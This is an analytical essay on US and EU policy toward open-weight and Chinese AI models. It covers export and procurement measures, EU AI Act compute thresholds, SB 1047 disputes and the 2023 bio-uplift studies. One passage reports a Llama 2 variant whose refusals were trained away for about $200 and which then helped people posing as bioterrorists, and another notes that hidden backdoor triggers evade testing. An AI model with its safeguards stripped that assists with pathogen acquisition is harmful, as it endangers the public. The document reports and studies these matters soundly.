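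The chances of federal AI safety rules are better than they were a few months ago. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, now argues that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of it wouldn't take effect until December 2028.

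### Measures aimed at Chinese models

An Entity List designation mainly controls what people may send *to* a listed company, so it would do less to stop downloads than its supporters and opponents tend to assume. Axios cites a source who says it would effectively cut off American access without a licence, but Z.AI was already on the list when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate the July breach. A listing doesn't remove the weights from anyone's server, though it makes it harder for the developer to get American chips and software and may scare off cautious corporate lawyers.

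The supply-chain powers are a better legal fit for a ban on use. In 2024 the Commerce Department used them to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. That worked partly because antivirus software is of little use without constant updates from its maker, whereas Alibaba's Qwen models keep working without Alibaba.

Making hosts liable would put the cost on companies that can reduce the risk. A cloud company can restrict a model's network access, keep records and test for insecure code. But the order considered in 2025 would also have required a guarantee of security, which no engineer could honestly give, because testing can't rule out a hidden trigger. Large hosts would probably have dropped Chinese models, and customers who still wanted them would have moved to smaller or foreign hosts. A duty to take specified precautions would make more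 sense, and it could apply to every model a company hosts.

Procurement bans are easier to enforce because an agency can write the condition into a contract and end the contract if the supplier breaks it. One source familiar with government discussions told Axios that procurement rules, along with Entity List threats and public pressure, were "slower and more durable" than an outright ban. But suppliers may not know which models are in the software they buy. Anysphere's customers learned only by accident that Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model, so a ban would need suppliers to tell their customers the name of every underlying model.

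The disclosure plan that Reuters reported in November would be the least burdensome of these measures. Companies would have to say on their websites which Chinese models they use. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration weighs forcing US companies to disclose Chinese AI model use*, officials see this as a way to discourage use of the models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It is unclear whether they would write a formal rule, and without one it is hard to see how they could punish a company that refused.

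A notice that only lists the Chinese models a company uses could mislead customers. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved American providers that keep the data separate. A company that sends its customers' questions directly to a Chinese developer might have to post the same notice. Customers would learn much more about the risk if the notice also included who runs the server and what the model is used for.

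### Offers to American developers

The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting the leading AI developers from antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may cooperate. The exemption would not protect them from lawsuits over harm. The developers have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so they can work together against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, they would in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models passed independent risk tests.

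The trade offers each side something and doesn't force anyone to publish. Its weakness is that, because it is voluntary, a developer that makes most of its money from closed models could decide that cooperating isn't worthwhile. A fixed schedule could also put pressure on the testers. If customers expect a new model in March, a test result that delays it until September will be unwelcome to everyone involved.

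Public funding has the widest support, including from the industry letter's signatories and the House chairmen. The September bill that The Star describes would promote American open models, but promotion alone won't produce a competitive model if developers can't afford to train one. Without a condition like Hedlin's safety standard, public funding would be available for dangerous models as well as harmless ones.

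### Why published weights are hard to control

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gives three difficult cases: an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, an American startup that improves one, and a modified version hosted in Europe.

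A hosting site can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by computing a short digital fingerprint and comparing it with a list, but even slight further training changes the fingerprint. If a startup lightly trained a banned model, the site could compare the weights themselves, since they would stay numerically close to the original. That takes more work, and someone has to decide how close the weights must be for the ban to apply. If the startup instead trained a new model on the banned model's answers, the weights might have no detectable resemblance to the original.

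An article in Just Security argues that export controls on American open models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. Even with these checks, a single approved user could post a copy. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

Khawam nevertheless thinks export controls can work at the right chokepoints. The essay *Responsibility follows control* suggests finding these points by asking who could still have changed the outcome. The developer decides what to test and whether to publish. A site such as Hugging Face can check uploaded files, show where a model came from and restrict access. A company that builds a product decides what data and tools the model can reach, which actions need human approval and what gets logged.

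Large cloud companies are probably the most useful place to limit misuse after a model is released, since most amateurs would have to rent the chips to run a model like GLM-5.2. A cloud company can check who its customers are and close the account of anyone who attacks a bank. It would have to do this without reading every customer's data, or it would take away the privacy that attracts hospitals to open models. Attackers could still rent chips from a foreign company.

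These limits matter less for a ban meant to change what large American companies do. Airbnb, for example, has lawyers and a public reputation, and would almost certainly comply. A ban could therefore reduce dependence on Chinese models while having almost no effect on attackers.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, already treats open and closed models differently. It exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, including the technical documents that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies building on their models. Developers of open models still need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and they must publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a free and open-source licence. Guidelines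 from the European Commission exclude licences that restrict commercial use or require very large users to negotiate, so some of the newer Chinese licences may not qualify.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

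DeepSeek's V3 shows how much the threshold can miss. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a third of the computing set as the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took more than ten times as much as V3 and exceeded the threshold, although V3 beat it in most of the test results DeepSeek published. More efficient training will widen this gap in coverage unless the Commission designates models by what they can do.

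The Act has applied these duties to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The rules cover Chinese and American developers that offer models in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but they are hard to collect from a company with no business in Europe. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights have been published, the order could at most remove the official copies.

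### Rules both sides could accept

Mandatory testing has supporters who otherwise disagree about open weights. OpenAI wants it despite signing the industry letter. MacCarthy, who opposes banning open models, also wants it. The Manhattan Institute wants many more open releases but would have independent testers check them first.

Both sides might accept a version that covers only models clearly more capable, in biology or hacking, than anything people can already download. It would apply the same tests to open and closed models, with a fixed deadline. Supporters of openness would get quick approval for most releases, including nearly all those from universities and startups. Amodei would get tests of the models that worry him, including Chinese ones if American hosts could carry only those that had passed. He would have to accept that people could still download models that hadn't passed from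 abroad.

The House chairmen and Samm Sacks, who thinks safety depends on who operates the server, could also agree on part of a security rule. For power grids, hospitals and federal systems, the model's operator would have to run a fixed copy on approved servers, limit what the model can access and test its code. These requirements would apply to models from every country. The chairmen would probably still want to bar Chinese models from the most sensitive jobs, and a ban limited to those jobs would cost American companies little.

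Business customers could reasonably expect to know which model the software they buy uses. If sellers had been required to name every underlying model, American or Chinese, Anysphere's customers would have known about Moonshot from the start. Companies would accept such a requirement more readily than a public list designed to embarrass them.

Inconclusive test results would be the hardest to agree on. Suppose the regulator's 60 days run out and it still can't tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. The signatories of the industry letter would probably publish, since nobody has demonstrated any harm, while Tse and colleagues would lean towards keeping the weights private. Congress could set the default by type of danger, allowing release when the doubt is about hacking and requiring a delay when it is about biology, where repairs take years.

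## How arguments on each side overreach

Congress would have to set that default during a public debate in which people on every side claim more than their evidence supports. Most of them also have a reasonable point, which a fair critic has to answer as well.

### Misdescribing the opponent

David Sacks argues that limits on open models would cripple startups such as Harvey, which trained Kimi K3 on legal data. According to Webull, he added that some closed developers would welcome the limits because it would eliminate competition. He is making three claims: some closed developers want the limits, the limits would reduce competition, and the developers want them for that reason.

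In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei concedes that a ban on business use of Chinese models "would protect US AI companies from competition", but adds, "that has never been my goal". He denies that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban on open weights.

The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. This report and Amodei's denial that Anthropic sought a ban on open models can both be true, though people have treated the report as proof that the denial is false. Anthropic openly asks for chip controls and a crackdown on mass distillation, which restrict Chinese rivals without banning any open model. Disproving the denial would require evidence that Anthropic had asked for a ban.

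Sacks has better evidence against OpenAI. The newsletter Newcomer reports that Dean Ball, a policy leader at OpenAI, expected the government to impose "large amounts of regulatory risk" on anyone using Chinese models. He expected agencies to be told to issue "soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Sacks denounced the remarks. But Newcomer wasn't sure whether Ball wanted this or only predicted it, and if he only predicted it, he wasn't asking for it. Still, someone who makes policy for a company that would benefit should say which he means.

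Hearsay makes the problem worse because it gives people a story they cannot check rather than a stated view they can argue with. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, recounts the investor Gavin Baker's claim on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks replied that Amodei had not addressed it personally. Amodei had written that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, but that this is very different from only a few companies surviving.

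Amodei also overstates his opponents' claims. He rejects the Nvidia letter's "assertions" that open models "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" and that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers", but he added the word "necessarily". The signatories wrote only that open models may be among "the most important paths" to safe and secure AI and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, but they did not write that defenders gain more than attackers.

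In Amodei's defence, the signatories hedge in places but state without qualification that open models "broaden defensive capability". Their advice to avoid restrictions also makes little sense if attackers gain much more than defenders. Amodei was therefore attacking a premise their argument depends on, but he should have said that they imply it rather than assert it.

### Arguing from motive

In an op-ed quoted in Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026), the venture capitalist Bill Gurley wrote that nearly everyone in the AI economy has a reason to prefer open models, except Anthropic and OpenAI, "whose fortunes depend on keeping it closed". He is right that money is involved, but the interests are more complicated than he describes.

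- **Closed developers** would face less competition if the government limited free rivals. But they also fear a government that decides which models may be sold. OpenAI had to work "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, as Greg Brockman told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.
- **Chip makers** sell to anyone who runs a model. Forlini points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so companies running open models could become its main customers.
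- **Cloud companies** earn money either way. They rent out the computers that run open models, but Amazon has also invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, Google's parent company in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed the letter.
- **Startups** that build on other people's models want them cheap. An executive at Replit, a coding company that signed the letter, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

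Share prices give a rough check on who loses when a strong open model appears. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared market moves around that release and the release of Kimi K3. Nvidia fell 17% after R1 and 4.6% around K3. The largest falls in July 2026 were at two other Chinese developers known for open models, Zhipu (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%). Futures tied to Anthropic fell 1.8%, and those tied to OpenAI fell 5%.

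Taboga warns that other news, including earnings reports and fighting between the United States and Iran, also moved prices, and that the futures may trade too thinly for their prices to be very informative. Even so, the pattern doesn't fit Gurley's account very well. Investors seem to have thought K3 mainly threatened other companies selling similar models. By contrast, Nvidia, which led the campaign for open weights, had suffered most from R1.

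#### What a motive shows

A motive can make a statement worthless as evidence, but it can't make the statement false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that open models need mandatory testing. If Anthropic would ask for testing whether or not it was needed, the request tells the reader nothing and the chance stays at 40%. Critics often reason as if it should fall. Now suppose an independent tester would ask for it 90% of the time if it was needed and 30% of the time if it wasn't. A request from that tester should raise the reader's estimate to 67%:

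$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 0.67.$$

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight for the same reason. For example, Amodei rejected a ban that would have protected his company, and the signatories admitted that published weights are hard to trace or take back. Motives matter most when outsiders have to take a company's word for something, such as the results of tests it ran in private, and much less when readers can check an argument themselves.

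Sacks also has financial interests. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that he made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. But this doesn't rebut his arguments, just as his remarks about profits don't rebut Amodei's.

#### The capture charge

The charge of regulatory capture is stronger when critics explain how the capture would work. Sacks says that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Amodei replied in August that his company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier developers and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set threshold.

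Such exemptions answer the charge for a small startup, but do less for Meta or a well-funded newcomer that wants to publish a frontier model's weights. Even an honest test would favour closed developers. A competent tester would remove an open model's safeguards before judging it, because users can do the same, while a closed model with equal abilities could pass with its safeguards on.

This advantage would reflect a real difference in risk, so it isn't regulatory capture by itself. Critics alleging capture would have a stronger case if a bill set its threshold just below a particular rival's model, or required a test that only one company has the equipment to run.

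### Evidence without a baseline

Two experiments from 2023 became standard evidence that language models, and open ones in particular, could help people start a pandemic, but neither included a comparison group that had only ordinary internet search.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible viruses and explained in general terms how to make them. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists had identified them, "even to people with little or no laboratory training".

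The second experiment, reported in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), was about open weights. Seventeen people posed as bioterrorists seeking the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose a virus that most people now have some immunity to, so a real attacker would have little reason to use it. Participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and could search the web for papers the models mentioned. The ordinary version nearly always refused, while the "Spicy" version, whose refusals someone had trained away for about $200, nearly always tried to help.

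No participant in the study obtained everything needed to acquire a pandemic agent in the one to three hours available, though one came very close. The researchers nonetheless concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the ability to acquire such agents.

The study compares a model that refuses with one that doesn't. It provides strong evidence that refusals in an open model are cheap to remove, but it can't show how much help either model gives beyond a search engine.

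#### The criticism

The blogger 1a3orn made this objection in *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 essay that traced the evidence behind a policy paper on open models. The essay sets two tests for any claim that a model helps attackers. First, the model must provide something people can't easily get elsewhere. Second, a lack of knowledge must be what stops attackers. If the hard part is laboratory work, a better explanation helps them little.

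According to 1a3orn, neither experiment meets the first test. The essay also rewrites a paragraph by Gopal and colleagues, replacing language models with "Google search", and the result reads as an equally good case against search engines. The parody is meant to show that the same argument would have condemned every earlier improvement in finding information, so it needs a further reason to single out language models.

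A co-author of the Gopal paper, posting online as "a g", accepted much of this, writing that the paper "doesn't really answer" whether open models of the time were worse than internet search. The team had considered a search-only group and decided against it. But the co-author maintained that the paper's main claim was about future models, which would be better tutors and make fewer mistakes.

That forecast is reasonable even without the experiment. A search-only group would have measured what Llama 2 added in 2023, but nobody can make that comparison for a model that doesn't exist yet. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly models improve, which the hackathon didn't measure.

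#### Where the critic overreached

*Propaganda or Science* has weaknesses too. It describes the policy paper as arguing for a ban on powerful open models. Readers replied that the paper asked developers to assess the risks and hold back a model if the risks outweighed the benefits, and that a footnote said the paper was not calling existing models too risky. The essay also notes that a single charity, Open Philanthropy, had funded much of the research, and suggests that the charity may have got the "science" it wanted. Funding is a good reason to check a study's design, but 1a3orn had already found the missing control group and could have criticized the research without this suggestion about the funder.

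The essay's example of the potential harm is also too small. It says a cure for several cancers could be worth a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. But Gopal and colleagues were worried about a virus that spreads from person to person, and Covid, which also spreads that way, killed millions.

Later researchers made the missing comparison between using models and using the internet alone. Participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* did much better with models, although the laboratory trial from the same period found no clear benefit. The critic was right about the 2023 evidence, but the paper being criticized was at least partly right about how models would develop. People who still cite either side's 2023 position as current knowledge are about three years out of date.

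### Misstating a bill

Both sides described California's Senate Bill 1047 badly in the months between its passage by the state senate and its veto. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The senate passed it 32 to 1 in May (Fortune, 2024), and the governor vetoed it on 29 September (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*).

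The startup investor Y Combinator organised a letter against California's Senate Bill 1047, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz built a website to stop it (Transformer, *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*). The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, answered both in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in August. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, raised worries similar to the companies' in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. Legislators amended the bill during this argument, so some claims were fairer when made than they look beside the final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

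| Claim | What the final text provides |
|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse (Y Combinator) | False. A senior officer signs a statement about the risks, and the state enforces the bill through civil lawsuits. |
| Developers would have to build in "kill switches" (Lofgren) | Half true. They must be able to shut down copies they control, which excludes copies that others have downloaded. |
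| The bill covers fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" (Andreessen Horowitz) | Out of date. Legislators added a minimum of $10 million. |
| The bill covers only models that cost over $100 million to train (Wiener) | Nearly true. It also covers very expensive fine-tuning of those models. |
| The state can sue only after a catastrophe (Wiener) | False. It can ask a court to stop a violation, and seek penalties if the violation creates an imminent threat to public safety. |

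#### The jail claim

Y Combinator's claim was based on a real clause in an earlier version of the bill, which made developers certify their model's risks under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying, so an honest mistake about misuse would not be a crime. Andreessen Horowitz then made a better version of the objection, arguing that officers would have to swear to guesses about unlikely disasters. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the lists useless. The final text requires a signed statement and doesn't mention perjury.

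In *Lies and deception*, Lovely calls the jail claim "flatly untrue", which is fair. But the title implies lying, which requires knowing that the claim is false, and founders who had read about a perjury clause may well have believed it. Lovely has a stronger case against Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 statement to President Biden that the "black box" problem of understanding AI models had been "resolved".

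#### Whether the bill would have stopped open releases

The bill's text does not fully support either Lofgren's or Wiener's claim about its effect on open models. Lofgren predicted that developers would stop publishing models because the bill made them liable for what others did with those models. Wiener wrote that the bill "does nothing to stifle the power of open source model development".

Wiener's bill barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified copy, would cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm. The tests had to consider what happened when someone removed the safeguards. A developer could therefore have been free to sell access to a dangerous model but not to publish its weights. The rule was meant to stifle open release of the most dangerous models, and Wiener would have done better to defend that aim.

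For everything else, the bill was milder than Lofgren suggested. It didn't count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is the substitution test from *Propaganda or Science*. Under this rule, the state could not have relied on an experiment like the 2023 hackathon without also showing what people could find with a search engine.

#### Startups and the moving threshold

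Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would soon cover many startups, noting that several had already raised more than $100 million. It also compared the computing threshold to export limits from the 1990s that would now apply to smartphones. But a startup that raises $100 million does not necessarily spend it all on training one model. The smartphone comparison also omits the bill's cost threshold. A newly trained model had to exceed $10^{26}$ operations *and* cost over $100 million. If the price of computing halved, a model that had cost $120 million to train would cost $60 million and fall outside the bill.

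The firm's argument about fine-tuning was stronger, because the draft it reviewed had a computing threshold but no minimum cost. Legislators later added one.

*Setting the Record Straight*, which supported the bill, rightly corrected House Democrats who thought developers would have to follow federal testing guidance. The bill only required developers to consider it.

### Using China as a conclusion

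Andreessen Horowitz also warned on its website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". The governor vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers closed most of the gap anyway. Stopping a safety rule evidently wasn't enough to protect the lead, though the gap might have closed faster if the bill had become law.

In 2026 people drew at least four conclusions from Chinese progress, each of which needs another premise.

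- **Publish more.** An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* says it is "a mistake to give up on open weight", because the success of Chinese models shows its value. This supports new American releases only if they would win users back, and if the gain would outweigh any danger they add.
- **Restrict Chinese models.** The House chairmen want to keep them out of sensitive American systems. They need to show that American use causes harm a restriction would prevent, and that the harm is larger than the cost of switching.
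- **Regulate less at home.** After Kimi K3 appeared, Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots", as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports. His argument needs evidence that regulation slowed American developers.
- **Cooperate.** The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the United States should at least consider "trying to work with China towards AI for global good" (Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*). He needs some reason to think that Beijing would accept limits and keep to them, when its companies are catching up without any.

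Sacks's missing premise is the easiest to check. When K3 came out, the government had no detailed safety standards for American models, so such standards can't explain how Moonshot caught up. Sacks could fairly cite the June export order, which took Anthropic's best models off the market for nearly three weeks, but that is much too short to account for the progress of Chinese developers since 2024.

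Another way to test these arguments is to ask what the speaker would say if China had fallen behind. Someone who favours light regulation could say that light regulation had worked, and someone who favours chip controls could say the same about chip controls. If the recommendation would be the same either way, Chinese progress isn't the reason for it.

### Stale figures and single benchmarks

Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Axios in July that "every metric is changing really fast right now." Kimi K3 was the most discussed open model that month, but by September GLM-5.3 had replaced it.

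Claims about cost go out of date just as quickly. When DeepSeek released R1, a million tokens of its output cost $2.19, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. By July 2026 the best Chinese models no longer cost a small fraction of what American ones did, though many people still assume they do. Taboga reports that running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 29%. A company could still save much more by choosing a less capable Chinese model such as GLM-5.2, which cost $712 to run on the same tests.

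DeepSeek put the cost of the main training run for R1's base model at about $5.6 million. This famous figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, so it is not comparable to an American developer's whole budget.

Old evidence can still be useful, but claims about what a model can't do go out of date fastest. Gopal and colleagues found in 2023 that removing an open model's refusals was cheap, and people can still do it. They also found that nobody got a complete plan, but that is weak evidence about today's models.

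#### From a leaderboard to a lost race

Sacks wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" after K3 took first place on Frontend Code Arena, where people compare interface code without knowing which model wrote it. Skill at building web pages is useful, but to draw a conclusion about national power from it, Sacks would have to show that K3 was also ahead in more important abilities, that China could run it on a large scale, and that this would give China a lasting economic or military advantage.

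The argument's first step fails because K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot struggled to run K3 on a large scale, and had to stop taking new subscribers when demand exceeded its computing capacity. But Sacks also said, correctly, that K3 scored "at or near the frontier" on other tests, and those results were more important than the web pages.

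People worried about misuse make the same kind of leap. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, collects examples such as a Vox headline warning that ChatGPT "could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy". A chatbot that explains a procedure removes only one of an attacker's obstacles. Still, the headline is hedged with "could", and the danger may be real even if the headline is premature.

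### A ban or no rules

In August Sacks summed up the dispute by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". This summary leaves out most of the options. A government could, for example, let developers publish nearly every model and test only the few most capable. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models", and Sacks favours addressing risks "in a targeted way". Their disagreement is about who would do the targeting and whether a developer would have to wait for permission.

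Sacks's objection to waiting is serious. He predicts "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" at an agency he compares to the department that issues driving licences. Kahn answers that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but not how fast an AI regulator would work. Inspectors can also close a restaurant after it makes someone ill, but acting after the harm is too late once a model's weights have been published. A fixed deadline for approval decisions would better address Sacks's concern about delays.

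Gopal and colleagues come close to the opposite extreme when they write that "societies do not share access to nuclear reactors". But they propose liability rather than a ban. Any developer that publishes a model's weights, or lets someone steal them, would be liable for a foreseeable catastrophe above a set size, whoever caused it. Developers would have to buy insurance, and the premium would rise with the model's biological abilities.

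Under the proposal, developers would pay almost nothing to release harmless models, but the premium for powerful ones would depend on the yearly probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 implies a fair premium of $10 million. A chance of 1 in 1,000 implies $1 billion, which for most developers would amount to a ban. The developer would also have to keep paying for as long as anyone could use the weights, which it cannot prevent. These are good reasons to doubt this version of the idea, but they concern prices and probabilities, which people don't discuss if they see only "ban" or "no ban" as options.

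### Questions for testing an argument

Six questions catch most of these errors:

1. Would the opponent recognise the position under attack?
2. Compared with what?
3. Which model does the evidence concern, and when did someone test it?
4. What else must be true for the evidence to support the recommendation?
5. If the claim depends on trust, what does the speaker gain from it?
6. Which options has the speaker left out?

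The Nvidia letter's paragraph on risk is among the more careful passages in the debate. It concedes the risks and the loss of control, but argues that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights", because defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and open models let many teams find and fix weaknesses.

The paragraph argues against a position held by the officials who were considering a ban on Chinese models in July, but not by Amodei. He wanted testing, and the paragraph doesn't address that. The admission about control is the most trustworthy part, since most of the signatories would rather it weren't true.

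The comparison is weaker because the signatories set defenders who have open models against defenders who have nothing comparable, although some can get a closed model through a trusted access programme. They name no model or date, so it is unclear whether they mean a model that matches what attackers already have or one far ahead of it. They also discuss only cybersecurity, while the prohibition they reject would cover models that might help with biology. They count what defenders gain from a release but not what attackers gain.

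The paragraph would be stronger if it made a narrower claim. If attackers can already download a model with the same hacking ability, and the new model gives no significant help with biological weapons in tests, then releasing it adds little danger and helps defenders whom closed providers won't serve. Amodei could agree with that, and a tester could check most of it before the release.
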